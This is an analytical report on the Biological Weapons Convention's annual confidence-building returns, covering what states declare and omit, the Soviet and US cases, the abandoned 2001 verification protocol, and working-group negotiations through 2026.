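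Larger countries have more elaborate procedures. The United States said in 2011 that it had built an electronic system to make its return more accurate, consistent and complete, and gave a typographical error as its example of inaccuracy. Such a system can detect a blank field, but it is unlikely to detect a project that somebody decided not to mention.

### What states report on each form

| Form | Subject | How states report it | What they can leave out |
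|---|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories at the highest safety level | Number of units, square metres, funders, description of work | Amounts of each organism; individual laboratories at lower safety levels |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes | Money, staff, square metres, description of work | Spending on each area of research; amounts of each organism |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | Dates, places, cases, deaths | Outbreaks the state considers normal |
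| C | Policy on publishing biological research | Description | Unpublished results |
| E | Laws on biological weapons, trade in pathogens, and laboratory safety and security | Yes or no | How well the state enforces them |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Dates and a summary | Spending, staff and most other details |
| G | Factories that make licensed human vaccines | Name, address, diseases | Production capacity; animal vaccines |

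The first form lists laboratories that work at biosafety level 4, which is for organisms that cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no effective treatment. The returns can reveal a lot about these laboratories. Australia's gives the size of the high-containment rooms at its animal health laboratory in Geelong, and names Hendra virus and SARS coronavirus as the only organisms that a Queensland laboratory held at that level. The US National Academies used Britain's return for 2010 to list eight such laboratories with their operators and funders.

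A state with no level 4 laboratory only has to indicate the highest level it has. Scientists can work with anthrax bacteria at lower levels, so a country could have dozens of laboratories that can do this work and report them all by answering "yes" once. Any that belonged to a biodefence programme might still appear in part 2.

Form B could reveal an accident at a secret weapons laboratory, but each state decides for itself which outbreaks are unusual enough to report. The 2011 conference acknowledged that no universal standard exists. Britain used the form to report that foot-and-mouth disease had probably escaped from a laboratory in 2007 and infected 238 animals at eight premises. This was an embarrassing admission, although the outbreak was already public knowledge.

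States can also be quite frank about past programmes on Form F. Britain described its wartime cattle cakes in 1992, even though states only have to go back to 1946. Twenty years later it added some wartime experiments on livestock diseases, which a review of its archives had uncovered. The correction shows that even a government that has admitted to a weapons programme may not know everything the programme did.

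### The biodefence form

In Part 2 of Form A, a state first declares, yes or no, whether it has a biodefence research programme anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. If it does, it describes each programme's objectives, main research activities, total funding and funding sources. It also reports what proportion of the money goes to contractors and other facilities outside the defence sector, what they do with it, and who reports to whom.

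The state then completes a separate sheet for every facility that devotes "a substantial proportion" of its resources to the programme. The sheet includes:

- the floor area of its laboratories at each safety level, in square metres
- the number of staff, divided into military and civilian and also by type of job, with their scientific disciplines and an approximate number of contractors
- the sources of funding, and the amounts for research, for development, and for test and evaluation
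- the publication policy and a list of the past year's public papers
- a short description of the work, including the organisms and toxins studied and any outdoor experiments with aerosols, which are clouds of fine particles or droplets

The form doesn't define "substantial". A state might not fill in a sheet for a laboratory that spends €3 million of its €100 million budget on biodefence, but would for one that spends its entire €1 million budget on it. The €3 million should still appear in the programme's total, but readers might not learn where the state spent it.

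States have to address nine named areas of research, such as treatment, detection, and studies of how organisms cause disease, but they don't have to report how much they spend on each. Two states could each report a €10 million programme even if one spent €9 million on vaccines and the other spent €9 million on making bacteria more virulent.

Dividing the money by research area would help, though some areas have both offensive and defensive uses. UNODA's guide lists typical activities of offensive and defensive programmes, and the study of virulence, of toxins, and of how microbes behave in air is on both lists. Work on evading detection, manufacturing an agent or delivering it is only on the offensive list, but a state with a secret weapons programme would be careful not to report such work. The guide distinguishes the two kinds of programme by their aim, as the treaty does.

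Britain had to make this kind of judgment about trials at sea between 1948 and 1955, in which its scientists released disease-causing microbes off the Bahamas and the Scottish coast. It listed the trials under its past defensive programme on the grounds that the data were relevant to defence, though it acknowledged that they began when it was also doing offensive research. The data probably were relevant to defence, but information on how a cloud of germs travels would also have been useful to someone designing a bomb.

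### What a reader learns from Germany's return

UNODA's guide reproduces much of Germany's return for 2011, which covers three ministries.

| Ministry | Funding in 2011 | Share spent on contractors or outside facilities | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | €9.13 million | About 13% | Medical protection, diagnosis, detection, decontamination |
| Health | €5.9 million | Less than 1% | Preparing for outbreaks and deliberate releases |
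| Interior | About €5,000 | 100% | Two workshops on laboratory testing |

The programme cost about €15 million, of which the Defence Ministry provided roughly 61 percent. The ministry spent €7.95 million at the armed forces' own institutes, which left €1.18 million, or 13 percent of its total, for outside work. The ministry's figures are consistent with one another, which suggests that somebody added them up carefully, but an official could also make an invented budget add up.

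One of the facility sheets describes the armed forces' Institute of Microbiology in Munich. The institute had 65 staff, 41 of them military, and 1,325 square metres of laboratories. Only 67 square metres were at level 3, and none at level 4. Its budget was about €5 million, of which 40 percent went to research, 25 percent to development, 25 percent to test and evaluation, and 10 percent to education and training. Germany added the education and training category itself.

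These percentages divide the work by stage rather than purpose, and a weapons programme would also involve research, development and testing. The description of the work is more informative. The institute developed ways to identify dangerous microbes quickly, built genetic databases for tracing their origins, produced test kits, and studied how the body responds to infection. It reported no outdoor aerosol experiments. Its papers included one on anthrax strains from Bulgaria and one on a natural case of glanders, a serious animal disease, in a camel in Bahrain.

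All of this looks like a defensive programme. The budget is about €77,000 per staff member, which has to cover salaries, supplies and equipment, so it leaves little room for a large secret project, though another budget could have paid for one. The published papers are the easiest part to check, because any microbiologist can read them and judge whether they match the description. But the return doesn't list the reports the institute sent to the Defence Ministry.

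The Defence Ministry's list of research areas doesn't mention how organisms cause disease, yet the Munich institute studied how the immune response contributes to illness from several dangerous bacteria. The mismatch probably has an innocent explanation, since such studies can help doctors diagnose and treat infections. But a reader can't tell how much of the €2 million research budget went to these studies, and knowing the amount wouldn't explain why the institute did them.

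The total may also cover more than biodefence. In the return Germany submitted in 2016, the Defence Ministry reported spending about €9.1 million, almost the same as in 2011. Lentzos describes this as money for medical defence against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. If the 2011 figure covered the same things, Germany spent less on biodefence than it seems.

Lentzos argues that complete and accurate yearly returns show other states what is normal for a country, so that they can notice a change. Munich's 2016 return gives the same floor area and the same total of 65 staff, with one fewer scientist and one more technician. If the institute had doubled its staff or built a level 4 laboratory, other states could have asked why. But the figures may also look steady because officials copied some of them from an earlier return. UNODA recommends starting each return from the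 previous year's and updating whatever has changed.

Germany recognised that foreign governments might want more than written declarations, so in August 2016 it let visiting experts into the Munich institute to compare what they saw with what it had declared. The treaty does not require such visits.

### Who reads the returns

States send their returns to the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which has four staff and depends on the treaty's members for funding. The unit shares the returns with every member on an electronic platform. Each state decides whether to make its return public as well, and by August 2025 about 65 percent of that year's returns were for members only. Germany has published its returns every year since 2007. Lentzos counted 18 states with biodefence programmes that made their returns public in 2016.

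The unit reports how many returns it has received but doesn't judge whether they are accurate or plausible. It would struggle to do so even with more staff. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on that August's meeting, notes broad agreement that the returns lack the detail needed to assess whether states are complying with the treaty.

That leaves members to read one another's returns, and many rarely do. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the officials responsible for preparing returns. Twenty-nine percent said they never looked at other countries' returns, 30 percent hardly ever, 34 percent sometimes and 7 percent (about four people) regularly. The sample was small, and intelligence analysts may read the returns more carefully than the officials who write them. Still, 77 percent of those who answered saw value in discussing returns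 collectively, which suggests they thought the existing level of review was inadequate. The United States (2012) had warned in a working paper that, without more review and use of the returns, even universal submission would be a "hollow, ceremonial accomplishment".

The BioWeapons Prevention Project, an international network of civil society groups, gathers public information about countries' biological activities for its *BioWeapons Monitor*. Its researchers can compare a published return with scientific papers and news reports, but they can't see the returns that states share only with other members of the convention.

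A government that finds something wrong with another state's return can raise the matter privately. The United States also publishes its judgments of other states' behaviour in yearly reports such as the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). But there is no agreed procedure for declaring a return false or making the state correct it. A member with a serious complaint has to use the treaty's general procedures, which begin with consultation between the states concerned or a meeting open to all members.

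These meetings have not settled much. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the members who examined the evidence couldn't reach a definite conclusion. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it, and the members again failed to agree. Part of that dispute concerns what belongs in a return. At the August 2025 meeting, Russia complained that states doing military medical research abroad leave it out of their CBMs. The present form calls for them to report it only if the foreign laboratory is under their "jurisdiction or control", and a state may pay for research in a laboratory that another government runs.

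The last resort is to ask the Security Council to investigate. Russia tried this in November 2022, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even with wider support, because those three countries, like Russia and China, can veto an investigation, including one into their own research.

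## How many states declare, and how far the declarations can be trusted

For most of the declarations' history, fewer than half of the convention's members submitted one. *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2022) gives the totals up to 2021. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) counts the declarations for 2023, and the Implementation Support Unit gave the figure for 2024.

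| Years | Returns in each year | Approximate share of members in the last of these years |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1991 | 17, 21, 19, 29, 43 | Over a third |
| 1992–1996 | 42, 39, 42, 51, 52 | Over a third |
| 1997–2001 | 46, 41, 38, 40, 41 | 28% |
| 2002–2006 | 41, 35, 43, 52, 58 | 37% |
| 2007–2011 | 66, 63, 67, 71, 69 | 42% |
| 2012–2016 | 69, 65, 72, 73, 83 | 47% |
| 2017–2021 | 78, 80, 82, 85, 92 | 50% |
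| 2022–2024 | Under 100, 104, 113 | 60% |

About one member state in six submitted a declaration in 1987, and in 2003 the share was still under a quarter. CBW Events gives the 2023 total as 106 instead of 104, perhaps because two declarations arrived late. By 12 September 2025, 108 members had submitted that year's declaration, so 2025 was on course for a new record.

Part of the growth probably came from better administration. Until 2006, the UN officials who received the returns had no explicit authority to send reminders or help struggling governments. They printed whatever arrived, in up to six languages, and the resulting document typically ran to more than 1,000 pages. The support unit took over in 2007 and began reminding members three months before the deadline. The number of returns rose from 58 to 66 that year and has not fallen below 63 since.

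Some members submit returns much more regularly than others. Nine countries submitted one in each of the 35 years to 2021: Britain, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia (at first as the Soviet Union), Spain and the United States. In August 2025 the unit's chief told a United Nations meeting that 63 members had submitted a return in each of the past six years. Another 35 had never submitted one, down from 62 in 2020. About 90 others had taken part at least once, but not in all six years.

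Most returns are not public. Between 2017 and 2021, members published 35 to 40 percent of them. Shearer and colleagues found only 31 public returns for 2023, from about a sixth of members. Belgium and the United States each submitted both a public and a restricted version that year.

The totals are also a poor measure of how much each state declared, because a return with one completed form counts the same as a return with six. A state can mark a form "nothing new to declare", and the support unit has noticed that states use this box in different ways.

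### Failing to declare is not the same as breaking the treaty

A state that sends no return has at most ignored a review conference's decision, and has not broken the ban on biological weapons. The states that had never sent one by 2021 included the Holy See, Tonga and Zambia. Most of the others were also small or poor, many of them in Africa, the Caribbean or the Pacific, and few had much biological research to declare.

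A regular return also doesn't show that a state is keeping the treaty. The US State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological weapons programmes, which both deny. If the accusations are right, both states have broken the treaty, though Russia has submitted a return every year and North Korea had submitted only one by 2021, in 1990.

Filing is weak evidence of compliance because states with secret programmes also have good reason to file. A missing return might attract attention, and a misleading one takes little effort to prepare.

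Israel has not signed the convention, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it, so none of the three is among the members that agreed to exchange returns.

### Why states don't submit returns, or don't read them

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews about what was wrong with the declarations. They spoke to 53 people from 24 countries who work with the declarations. Thirty-eight worked on or with national delegations to the convention, and 15 were independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks to individuals, so officials could speak more frankly, but readers can't tell which government a complaint came from.

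The sample leans towards states that take part. Of the 23 delegation interviews, 17 were with countries that submitted returns regularly, and only two were with countries that had submitted few or none. Most of the explanations for staying away therefore come from officials whose governments do take part. The support unit has also heard little from absent members about their reasons.

Many interviewees mentioned the work of finding out who does relevant research and collecting the information. In the support unit's 2024 poll of officials who prepare returns, a third said they spent more than two weeks on the task, and 42 percent had done the job for only one or two years. In small governments, the same few people may also have to report on export controls, disease surveillance and other treaties.

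The first return takes the most effort, since officials can later update the previous year's. Shearer and colleagues found that of the 128 states that had submitted a first return by 2020, 88 submitted one in at least half of the following years. This suggests that helping a state with its first return could have lasting effects. But some of those 88 may have kept submitting because they already had more staff or more interest in the treaty.

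Officials also have less reason to prepare a return if they think nobody will use it. Low participation makes the returns less useful, which further discourages participation. Some governments regard the exchange as voluntary.

Reading the returns also takes work. Interviewees said that even rich governments couldn't study all of them, so those governments might concentrate on neighbours, countries with similar programmes, or states they already suspected. About a third of the returns submitted between 2017 and 2021 were not in English. One interviewee recalled that translating them all by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's annual budget. Since March 2024 the unit's website has offered automatic translation, but only for public returns, because the text has to pass through an outside company's software.

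A reader may also find the same information sooner elsewhere. News of outbreaks appears online within days, and anyone can search databases of scientific papers. Several interviewees wanted a routine way to ask about anything odd in a return, but worried that states would treat questions as an audit and stop taking part.

Many interviewees doubted that the returns were accurate and complete. Some thought governments were unlikely to include anything incriminating, or anything that wasn't already available elsewhere. Interviewees also described innocent causes of error, such as different ideas of what counts as biodefence, mistranslated terms, and officials who didn't know about a programme. An omission is therefore a reason to ask questions, but weak evidence of bad faith.

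Even a correct return may be less informative than it once was. Biologists can now do some work on a small scale that used to require growing large amounts of a dangerous organism. Several interviewees argued that floor area and staff numbers had become less useful for identifying a laboratory that could switch to weapons work.

### The Soviet Union declared while it cheated

The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 while it was expanding its biological weapons programme. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also developed vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme as a whole. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, and tried to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

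Soviet officials submitted a return every year from 1987, but none of the returns disclosed the weapons programme. The early forms made this omission fairly easy because they had no place to declare past or present weapons work. An official could give a laboratory's true address and floor area, describe its vaccine research and leave out the rest. A foreign visitor who checked the address and floor area would have found them correct.

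Other governments learned much more from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an effort far larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave his own detailed account.

Physical evidence also contradicted Soviet officials, who blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the victims had been at the time, and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. The outbreak came too early for the declarations to cover it, but this kind of evidence can test a government's account of a secret laboratory.

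After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. The members had recently added a form for past offensive and defensive work. Russia used it in 1992 to declare that an offensive programme had existed from 1946 until March 1992. By Russia's account, the programme had continued for more than four years after the first Soviet return.

American and British officials considered Russia's 1992 declaration seriously incomplete. The State Department has since complained repeatedly that Russia's returns don't adequately show whether it destroyed the programme's weapons-related material or converted it to peaceful uses. Russia had admitted to the largest known violation of the treaty, but other states still couldn't tell from its declaration how much of the programme was left.

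The Soviet returns failed mainly because they were incomplete. Some of their statements were probably correct, and checking those would have made the returns look more trustworthy than they were. Where officials described a weapons laboratory as civilian, the return also misstated the most important fact, the laboratory's purpose, and a check of names, addresses and room sizes would not have revealed that.

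The new form did make it harder to mislead by saying nothing. Before 1991 a government could submit a full set of forms without addressing past weapons work. The new form asked about that work directly, so a government had to admit to it, deny it or leave the question unanswered. The question can't force an honest answer, but other governments can compare the answer with what defectors and intelligence agencies tell them.

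### The American projects that became public in 2001

On September 4, 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* on three secret American projects that the government had not included in its yearly returns.

| Project | Agency | What it did or planned | What the agency wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | Central Intelligence Agency | Built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs | How well such a weapon would work |
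| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and grew a harmless relative of anthrax | Whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to recreate a genetically altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described | Whether the American vaccine would protect against it |

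The government said that all three were defensive and complied with the treaty. Critics objected most strongly to the bomblet. The convention's exception for protective purposes covers microbes, but not weapons or delivery equipment designed for hostile use. Officials had disagreed about this before the project became public. The project's defenders could reply that the copies contained no dangerous germs, and that a model built to study a threat isn't designed for hostile use.

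The US government defended the three projects as biodefence, which is also an argument that it should have declared them. If they were biodefence, they seem to belong in the summary of research on the biodefence form.

But the form requires only a programme's main activities, and officials could have considered a few small intelligence projects too minor to list. Jefferson's anthrax strain was also still only planned in September 2001, and the return due that April covered work done in 2000.

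Secrecy was probably the more important reason. A description of Clear Vision might have shown other countries which weapons worried American intelligence, and announcing Bacchus while it was under way would have ruined its test of whether anyone would notice the factory. These concerns justify leaving out technical details and some delay, but they are less convincing as reasons for never mentioning the projects, since a sentence or two after the work had finished would have given away very little.

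On balance, the returns were incomplete by the standard the members had set themselves, even if the forms were loose enough to make the omissions legally defensible. The omissions do not show that the projects broke the treaty. Whether they did depends on the purpose of the work and, for the bomblet, on how to interpret the ban on equipment.

A foreign inspector who came across the Nevada factory while it was running would have found equipment for growing bacteria and a relative of the anthrax bacterium, at a site the government had told nobody about. A small weapons project might have looked much the same. If the United States had declared the factory, other states would still have had to take its word about the purpose, but they would have had one less reason to be suspicious.

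The Soviet Union and the United States both submitted returns every year, and both made serious omissions, but the Soviet Union had a weapons programme and the United States probably did not. To tell the two cases apart, other states needed to know what each omitted project was for. In the Soviet case, they learned this largely from people who had worked on the programme.

### What the declarations have been good for

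Shearer and colleagues conclude that the declarations have done little to achieve their central aim of raising confidence that states are complying. The people they interviewed were more positive about the benefits to the governments that prepare the declarations.

Many delegations said that collecting the information had helped them understand their own country's research. Officials learned who was responsible for which laboratory, got to know people in other ministries, and noticed gaps in national law. CBW Events also notes that the work brings together departments that rarely discuss the treaty with each other. This matters for compliance because a government must also prevent forbidden work by private laboratories, and it can hardly do so without knowing what they are doing.

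Interviewees from poorer countries were particularly interested in finding partners. A return can show that a country lacks a certain kind of laboratory or law, and another government can then offer help. Encouraging such help was one of the original aims of the exchange, along with reducing suspicion, and it doesn't depend on detecting false returns.

The declarations also take little work to prepare. If an official spends an average of two weeks on each return, 113 returns take about 226 weeks, or around five years of one person's work. The real figure is higher because other people have to answer the official's questions. It would still be tiny compared with what it takes to maintain an international inspectorate, so the exchange could be worth the effort even if it didn't achieve very much.

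Members have submitted more than 2,300 returns since 1987, and a government can use this archive to see whether another state has changed its account of an old programme. For example, Russia acknowledged an offensive Soviet programme in its 1992 declaration, which is awkward for Russian officials who have since denied that there was one.

Interviewees stressed that analysts need to combine the returns with other sources. Even an incomplete return can be valuable when they do. For example, if satellite images show a high-security laboratory that a state left off its list, other governments can ask about that specific omission, which they couldn't do if the state had never agreed to provide a list.

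## Attempts to strengthen the Convention's declarations

A confidence-building return is a form that a government fills in and no one is required to check. Since the early 1990s, members of the Convention have discussed making submission a legal duty and adding a procedure for questioning returns, visits to listed sites, and investigations of unlisted ones, but so far they have mostly agreed on ways to make the form easier to submit.

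### The technical study of 1992 and 1993

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts whether verifying the treaty was scientifically and technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, reported in September 1993 on 21 possible measures. Governments could carry out some from a distance, such as following scientific publications, comparing trade records and studying satellite images. Others required people on site to interview staff, identify important equipment, audit records or take samples.

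The experts considered how well each measure could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would endanger commercial secrets. They found that no single measure would be enough. Satellite photographs of a building do not show what is growing inside, and testing a sample can identify a bacterium but not the laboratory's reason for keeping it. But they thought some measures would be useful, especially in combination. For example, an auditor who knows from trade records how much growth medium a factory bought can ask to see what the factory made with it.

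Living organisms are harder to audit than nuclear material. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) explains that inspectors can compare the quantity of nuclear or chemical material entering a plant with the quantity leaving it, but the quantity of living organisms changes as they reproduce and die. It adds that nobody has examined the science of verifying the convention so thoroughly since 1993.

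### What the draft protocol would have added

In 1994 the members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, to turn such measures into a legally binding protocol. By March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have created an organisation with its own inspectors.

| Element | What it would have added to a return | What could still go wrong |
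|---|---|---|
| Mandatory declarations | A legal duty to report biodefence programmes, certain high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and work with listed organisms | A state could submit a false or incomplete declaration |
| Random visits | Inspectors would see some declared sites for themselves | The host could limit what they saw, and they would not visit undeclared sites |
| Clarification procedure | Members could ask about gaps and contradictions, first in writing and then in talks or a visit | A state could give a plausible false answer |
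| Investigations | Inspectors could go at short notice to a suspected weapons facility, declared or not, or to the scene of a suspected attack | Members might not approve the investigation, or evidence might disappear before it began |

Choosing sites at random meant that a visit implied no accusation and that a government writing a declaration could not know which parts inspectors would check. Suppose states had declared 1,000 facilities and inspectors visited 100 a year. Each facility would have a 10 percent chance of a visit in any year and about a 41 percent chance of at least one in five years. An official who had invented a vaccine programme to explain a laboratory would have to keep the staff, records and equipment consistent with the story all that time.

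A state could avoid this by leaving the laboratory off its declaration, which is roughly what the Soviet Union did with its weapons work. Random visits would never have reached such a site. The protocol relied on investigations to cover undeclared sites, and an investigation could begin only if another state had suspicions and was willing to voice them.

### Why the United States rejected it

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would fix it. Many other delegations had hoped to finish the protocol that summer. The negotiation depended on consensus, so it soon stopped.

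Mahley argued that the protocol would do little to catch or deter cheats. Many ordinary laboratories and factories could contribute to a weapons programme, and declarations would cover only a fraction of them. A government with something to hide could keep it away from declared sites or prepare an innocent explanation. Visits could also expose the secrets of honest states. Visitors to an American biodefence laboratory might learn which threats the country couldn't yet defend against, and visitors to a drug company might learn how it grew a valuable organism. The United States also worried that the protocol would weaken the export controls that the country and its allies used to keep sensitive equipment from suspected weapons programmes.

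The same visits could be too weak to find weapons and still strong enough to reveal secrets, although some critics thought this contradictory. A cheat would have more reason than a drug company to prepare for a visit, and would prepare more carefully. But the argument about secrets looks weaker because the host would have decided how much access to give on a random visit, so a company could have covered equipment or kept visitors out of a room. International inspectors had also been visiting private chemical plants since 1997 under the treaty banning chemical weapons, which has rules for protecting confidential information.

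The doubt about whether visits would catch cheats is harder to answer. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories, two of which do weapons work. If they recognise one of the two and misread 2 percent of the innocent laboratories, they will suspect 21 laboratories, 20 of them wrongly. Supporters of the protocol replied that a visit didn't have to prove anything by itself, because it was meant to raise questions and make cheating harder. They also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for narrower declarations and visits, and so were partly responsible for the weak result.

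Experience from the 1990s supports both sides. Inspections helped expose weapons programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq, but both relied on outside information. When American and British experts visited Soviet laboratories in January 1991, they found a chamber for testing aerosols with explosives, which is hard to explain as vaccine research. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik had already told their governments what to look for. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors learned from suppliers that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq couldn't account for much of it, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological agents for weapons. The inspectors in Iraq also had the Security Council behind them and much wider access than the protocol would have given anyone, and few governments would accept inspectors with such powers on their own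 territory.

About six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* revealed the three American projects missing from the country's returns. Random visits might not have uncovered them, but the news strengthened the suspicion that the United States had been protecting its biodefence work from scrutiny as much as from espionage.

At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference was suspended for a year. When it resumed, members agreed only to hold yearly meetings on narrower subjects. They never formally abolished the group, and diplomats still add a clause to new texts saying that its mandate is unaffected.

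### Making returns easier to submit

Members turned to improvements that didn't require a new treaty. Besides reminders and electronic submission, the support unit and several governments began offering courses for the officials who prepare returns. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a state first sends only the forms it has the information for and adds the rest in later years. A network of experts to help governments that asked for it was proposed in 2012, and members were still discussing versions of the proposal in 2025.

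At the August 2025 session in Geneva, Bhutan said that smaller states were held back mainly by a lack of resources rather than a lack of political will. Other delegations agreed. A delegate from Belarus praised a course and said it hadn't been politicised, although Belarus is often at odds with the Western governments that pay for much of this help. Some delegations warned against accepting returns only through the electronic platform, because a few governments might not be able to use it.

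These measures probably helped increase the number of returns, though nobody has separated their effect from that of the reminders or of growing interest in disease since the Covid-19 pandemic. They can also prevent honest mistakes, since a trained official is less likely to misread a question or overlook a laboratory. But training would help an official with orders to conceal something fill in the form more competently too.

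### Inviting other states to look

Some governments have also invited foreign experts to examine their work. France held the first peer review in Paris in December 2013, when experts from nine countries, including China, India and the United States, studied how France carries out the treaty. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands later reviewed one another, and Germany opened its Munich biodefence institute to foreign experts in 2016.

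A visit to Georgia in November 2018 was a harder test, because Russia, another member, had accused the host. Russian officials had suggested that the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money, was a cover for weapons research. Georgia invited experts from 17 countries to see the laboratory for themselves. Russia declined an invitation to take part.

The visitors spent two days at the centre. Lentzos, one of the visitors, wrote afterwards that they had access to the whole site, examined documents and interviewed staff. They concluded that the centre was very open about its activities, and saw nothing unexpected for a legitimate laboratory of its kind.

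The visit provided better evidence than a return could, because the visitors could ask why a scientist was working on a particular organism, then ask somebody else and compare the answers. But it was arranged in advance and lasted only two days, a short time to learn what a laboratory has been doing for years. The visit did not settle the dispute, and Russia continued to make its accusations. None of its experts had taken part, so it had no findings of its own to reconcile with those accusations.

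Voluntary visits also can't be relied on to reach a secret weapons programme, because the government running it can decline to invite anyone or invite them to a different laboratory. Governments therefore disagree about whether to encourage such visits. Supporters see them as a cheap way to try out methods that inspectors might one day use. Others fear that states will treat them as a substitute for binding verification.

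### The working group set up in 2022

In December 2022 a review conference created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, with 15 days of meetings a year for four years. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said that the main achievement was breaking a 21-year deadlock and putting verification back on the agenda. But the group decides by consensus, so any one of the convention's 189 members can block a decision.

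In December 2024, most delegations to the Convention's working group wanted a special conference in 2025 to create two new bodies, one to advise on scientific developments and one to help members use biology for peaceful purposes. The plan collapsed after Russia, near the end of the session, put forward an interpretation of the group's mandate that the other delegations didn't share.

#### The August 2025 session

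The chairman, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, brought a draft to the August 2025 session. Its proposals on declarations were training, the step-by-step approach, a better electronic platform and a review of the forms. Delegates worried that more detailed forms, though more informative, might reduce the number of returns. Several supported making the returns mandatory, which would end the old argument over whether states have to submit them. Russia wanted to add animal vaccine factories to the forms, in addition to its proposal on military laboratories abroad.

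Delegates made clear that the existing returns couldn't simply become the declarations in a verification system. They largely agreed that such a system would begin with each state collecting information and declaring it to an international body, which would evaluate it. They disagreed about what should happen next, and some objected to letting the evaluators use "open sources", a term that can cover everything from scientific papers to newspaper reports.

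Meyer proposed a separate working group to resolve this, meeting for 20 days a year. The support unit estimated that the group would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 percent of the Convention's budget. Verification would cost far more. CBW Events observes that doubling spending on inspections doesn't double confidence, so governments would have to decide how much verification is enough.

#### The October 2025 draft

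The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which Meyer submitted on October 1, turned these ideas into recommendations.

| On declarations | On verification |
|---|---|
| The support unit trains officials and helps states that ask | A new working group, open to all members, develops specific measures, which may be legally binding |
| States that struggle send partial returns for now, with complete ones as the goal | The group considers mandatory declarations |
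| Members review the forms in 2027 and then once every five years | It considers checks both at sites and from a distance |
| The support unit compiles facts about submissions to help identify trends | It considers ways to investigate suspected violations quickly |
| A new platform collects lessons from voluntary visits | It considers whether to create a permanent organisation |

The left-hand column lists steps that members could start almost at once. The right-hand column lists subjects for another negotiation, several of which appeared in the 2001 protocol. The draft also encouraged states to hold trial inspections with industry and report the results to the new group. These trials could provide evidence on the old American objection, because a company that had hosted one would know whether it could protect its secrets.

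The draft would have enlarged the support unit from four staff to seven. Most of the extra work would have come from the two new bodies and from helping governments. The draft gave the unit no authority to judge whether a return was true.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, one that everyone could trust. CBW Events asks whether states would trust a shared system if they couldn't see how it reached its conclusions, and whether it might leak secret information used to train it. By itself, such a system would also have the difficulty that VEREX found with other remote measures. It might detect that a country's published papers didn't match its return, but somebody would still have to find out why.

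### What members had agreed by December 2026

The group missed its target of finishing in 2025. It spent the December session reading the draft paragraph by paragraph, and by the second evening it had reached page 8 of 29.

CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus by February 2026 for a new working group on verification. Delegations still disagreed about its task. Some argued that verification can work only if all of it is legally binding, while others wanted to combine binding and voluntary measures. The United States proposed limiting verification to the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. That would leave out the ban on helping others acquire them and Article X, which promises members access to equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some states wanted to verify Article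 X as well.

The August 2026 session began badly, with delegations objecting in the formal meeting to passages they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer reminded them that diplomats are "paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody". Smaller groups then made better progress. On the last afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript, Australia asked for more time to study the remaining paragraph on declarations because its small delegation hadn't been able to attend every group. Australia sent word of its approval before the meeting ended, which completed the section on declarations. Delegates also settled almost all the remaining points on what the new verification group would discuss.

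The support unit calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, at least informally. The figure makes the report sound closer to completion than it was, because the agreement is provisional. If members don't accept the whole report, none of them is bound by the parts it accepted earlier. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) and the transcript show that the main obstacles had little to do with declarations:

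- **Sanctions and export controls.** Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, and exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes this issue as deeply contested.
- **Money for assistance.** The United States objected to letting the planned fund accept contributions from donors that aren't members of the treaty, such as the European Union.
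- **Consensus.** Russia and a few others want the new bodies to decide everything by consensus. Other states fear that this would give each member a veto.
- **Yearly meetings.** Members disagree about whether these meetings may take decisions or must leave them to the review conference, which is held every five years.

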